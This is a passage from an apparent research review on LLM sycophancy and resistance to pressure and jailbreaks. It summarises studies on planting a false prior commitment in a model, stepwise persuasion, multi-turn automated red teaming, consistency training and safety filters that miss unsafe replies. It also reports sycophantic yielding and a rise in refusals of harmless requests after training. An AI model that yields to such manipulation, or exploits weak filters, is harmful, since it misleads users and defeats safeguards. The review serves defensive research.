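Reasoning before answering is more promising. It halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' study, and when Yang and colleagues retested two models with maximum reasoning, neither ever adopted a user's wrong answer to a puzzle. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested four countermeasures, including step-by-step reasoning. The best single countermeasure reduced sycophancy by 23–28 percentage points in a Llama model, 27–34 in a Qwen model and 16–18 in a GPT model. The paper suggests that gaps in ability limit further progress in weaker models, which fits the evidence that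 models yield most when they lack the relevant knowledge.

Reasoning is a less dependable protection against harmful requests. A model can't check whether to trust a user's stated purpose the way it can recalculate a sum. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. To find the sentences that settled the outcome, the researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times. The reasoning influenced whether the model refused, but it could lead to either result. The models that Meincke and colleagues persuaded also reasoned before they answered.

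### Three predictions from research on attitudes

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, July 2026) tested three predictions from research on people: they accept views close to their own and reject distant ones, they defend positions they have committed to, and a single ally helps them resist a majority. Eight models rated 78 moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, and the researchers measured how pressure changed each model's probabilities for the seven ratings. Because the dilemmas have no correct answer, the results show when models change their ratings but not whether they should.

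**Distance.** When an argument recommended a rating one or two points away, the models moved 30–50% of the way towards it. When the rating was at least four points away, they moved only 7–24% of the way. The drop was significant in five of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead gave more weight to the recommended rating when it was further away. Indecision may partly explain the general pattern, since a model that is close to choosing either 5 or 6 needs little persuasion to switch. The pattern didn't hold for a small set of factual questions. If the pattern is real, an attacker would do better to move a model's judgement in small steps than to argue for an extreme position at once, but Wang and Koch tested only single steps.

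**Commitment.** Commitment protects a person's own answer, but a false claim of commitment made GPT-4o easier to manipulate, because the model had no memory with which to check it. The researchers told each model that it had previously chosen a rating that it didn't in fact prefer. GPT-4o then favoured the false rating over its own in 91% of trials, compared with 44% when the prompt attributed the same rating to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. The five newer models favoured the rating they had supposedly chosen in only 12–42% of trials.

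Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original rating. Seven of the eight models kept 26–47% of the planted positions, and Qwen 2.5 kept 86%. They compare this persistence to human commitment, but the prompt with the counterargument also repeated the planted position, so the models may have been responding to the same cue again.

**Allies.** Seven of the models also discussed the dilemmas, each with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. The five stronger models kept their initial view when one copy supported it and two opposed it. Three of these gained more confidence in their view with one ally than with three. This goes beyond the human finding that an ally limits conformity. When all three copies opposed them, the stronger models gave up their view in 41.5% of trials, and the two weaker models did so in 91.5%.

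A single correct ally made almost no difference on average in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. The two studies' results may differ because the allies gave arguments in the newer study but only answers in the earlier one. The studies also used different models and tasks.

### Does an early refusal protect?

A refusal is also a kind of commitment, and conversations that start with one are much less likely to end in a successful attack. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had a program hold five-turn conversations with six models in seven languages (*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*). By the fifth turn, the attack had succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.6% of those where the model refused the first message.

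These two figures aren't a fair comparison. The 54.7% includes the refused conversations, which were 29% of the total. It also counts any success up to the fifth turn, and 30.5% of all conversations had already produced an unsafe reply at the first. A conversation that began with a refusal had, by definition, not succeeded at that point. A fairer comparison looks only at conversations that were still safe after the first reply:

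| First reply | Share of all conversations | Attack succeeded later |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 30.5% | – |
| Safe, but not a refusal | about 40.5% | about 55% |
| Refusal | 29% | 6.6% |

The middle row follows from the published averages, assuming no reply counted as both a refusal and unsafe. The gap remains large, but it doesn't show that the refusal protected the model.

Models refused 49% of opening messages from a public benchmark, which were mostly blunt questions, but only 12% of those written by human testers. A model that recognises a blunt question as dangerous will probably also recognise the next question on the same subject, whether or not its refusal is still in the conversation. The low success rate may therefore reflect the kind of request. The attacking program also didn't go back and reword refused messages, which some stronger attacks do.

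To measure the effect of the refusal itself, researchers would have to keep the messages the same and change only the model's first reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues did something close to this when they inserted refusals into attack conversations, and the models complied less often. Jordan cites a 2023 experiment in which adding invented examples of refusals to the prompt also reduced attack success. A refusal can therefore protect a model, but in Jordan's own experiment, refusing an unrelated request made five models less willing to answer a mild one and two Claude Opus models more willing. An attacker can also remove any protection by starting a new conversation.

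### Inoculation and retraining

In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can better resist a persuasive argument if they have already heard a weakened version of it with a rebuttal. He compared this to vaccination.

The nearest evidence from suggestibility tests is weaker. Gudjonsson and colleagues describe a study that tested 128 children twice, six months apart. The second time, the children gave in to leading questions slightly less, but they changed their answers after criticism as much as before and added many more false details to their recall (d = 0.85, a large effect). They were also older and heard a different story, so practice may not explain the improvement. If it does, the benefit did not carry over to criticism.

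Knowing about persuasion tactics can also protect people. Jordan cites research in which negotiators who recognised the door-in-the-face technique trusted the other side less. It is unclear whether models benefit in the same way. Meincke and Shapiro report that newer models do, but Jordan found no sign of it.

For models, the closest equivalent of inoculation is training on examples of pressure. For each model, Irpan and colleagues collected between 830 and 1,330 harmful requests that it refused when they were plainly worded but answered when they were disguised. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the disguised version as it would to the plain one. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including those for a version of preference training that also penalised the harmful answer.

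| Training | Successful attacks, first set | Successful attacks, second set | Harmless requests answered, alarming wording | Harmless requests answered, styled like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Match the reply to the plain request | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Match the internal activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

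Training the model to match its plain reply stopped nearly all attacks in the first set, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Most users rarely send such requests. The two harmless sets contained only 86 and 105 of them, so the exact refusal rates are uncertain. With milder settings, the model refused fewer harmless requests but also resisted fewer attacks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but they didn't test this.

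The same method reduced sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. Gemma 3 4B avoided a user's wrong answer on 74.0% of questions, up from 62.1%, and its accuracy on the unmodified questions hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 86.0% to 89.2%. The user's suggestion was always wrong in these tests, so a model that had learned to ignore every suggestion would do just as well, and the results can't show whether the trained models would still accept a valid correction.

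Consistency training teaches a model to respond as if the pressure weren't there. Unlike inoculation, it uses attacks at full strength and teaches no rebuttal. Irpan and colleagues demonstrated the idea most directly before any training, by copying a small model's activations from a prompt without a user's opinion into one with it. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. This is unlike a person resolving to disagree, because the researchers removed most of the pressure's influence before the model began to answer.

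Some protection comes from outside the model. Developers often add a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers, and Jordan counted these blocks separately from refusals because nothing said earlier in the conversation could change them. Similarly, a lawyer who stops an interview protects a suspect without making them less suggestible.

Filters also make mistakes. When Singhania and colleagues used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge their conversations, it found a fifth to a quarter as many successful attacks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a manual check suggested that it had missed many unsafe replies. A chatbot's attack success rate depends on both the model and its filter, so a low rate may come from a good filter around a model that is easy to persuade.
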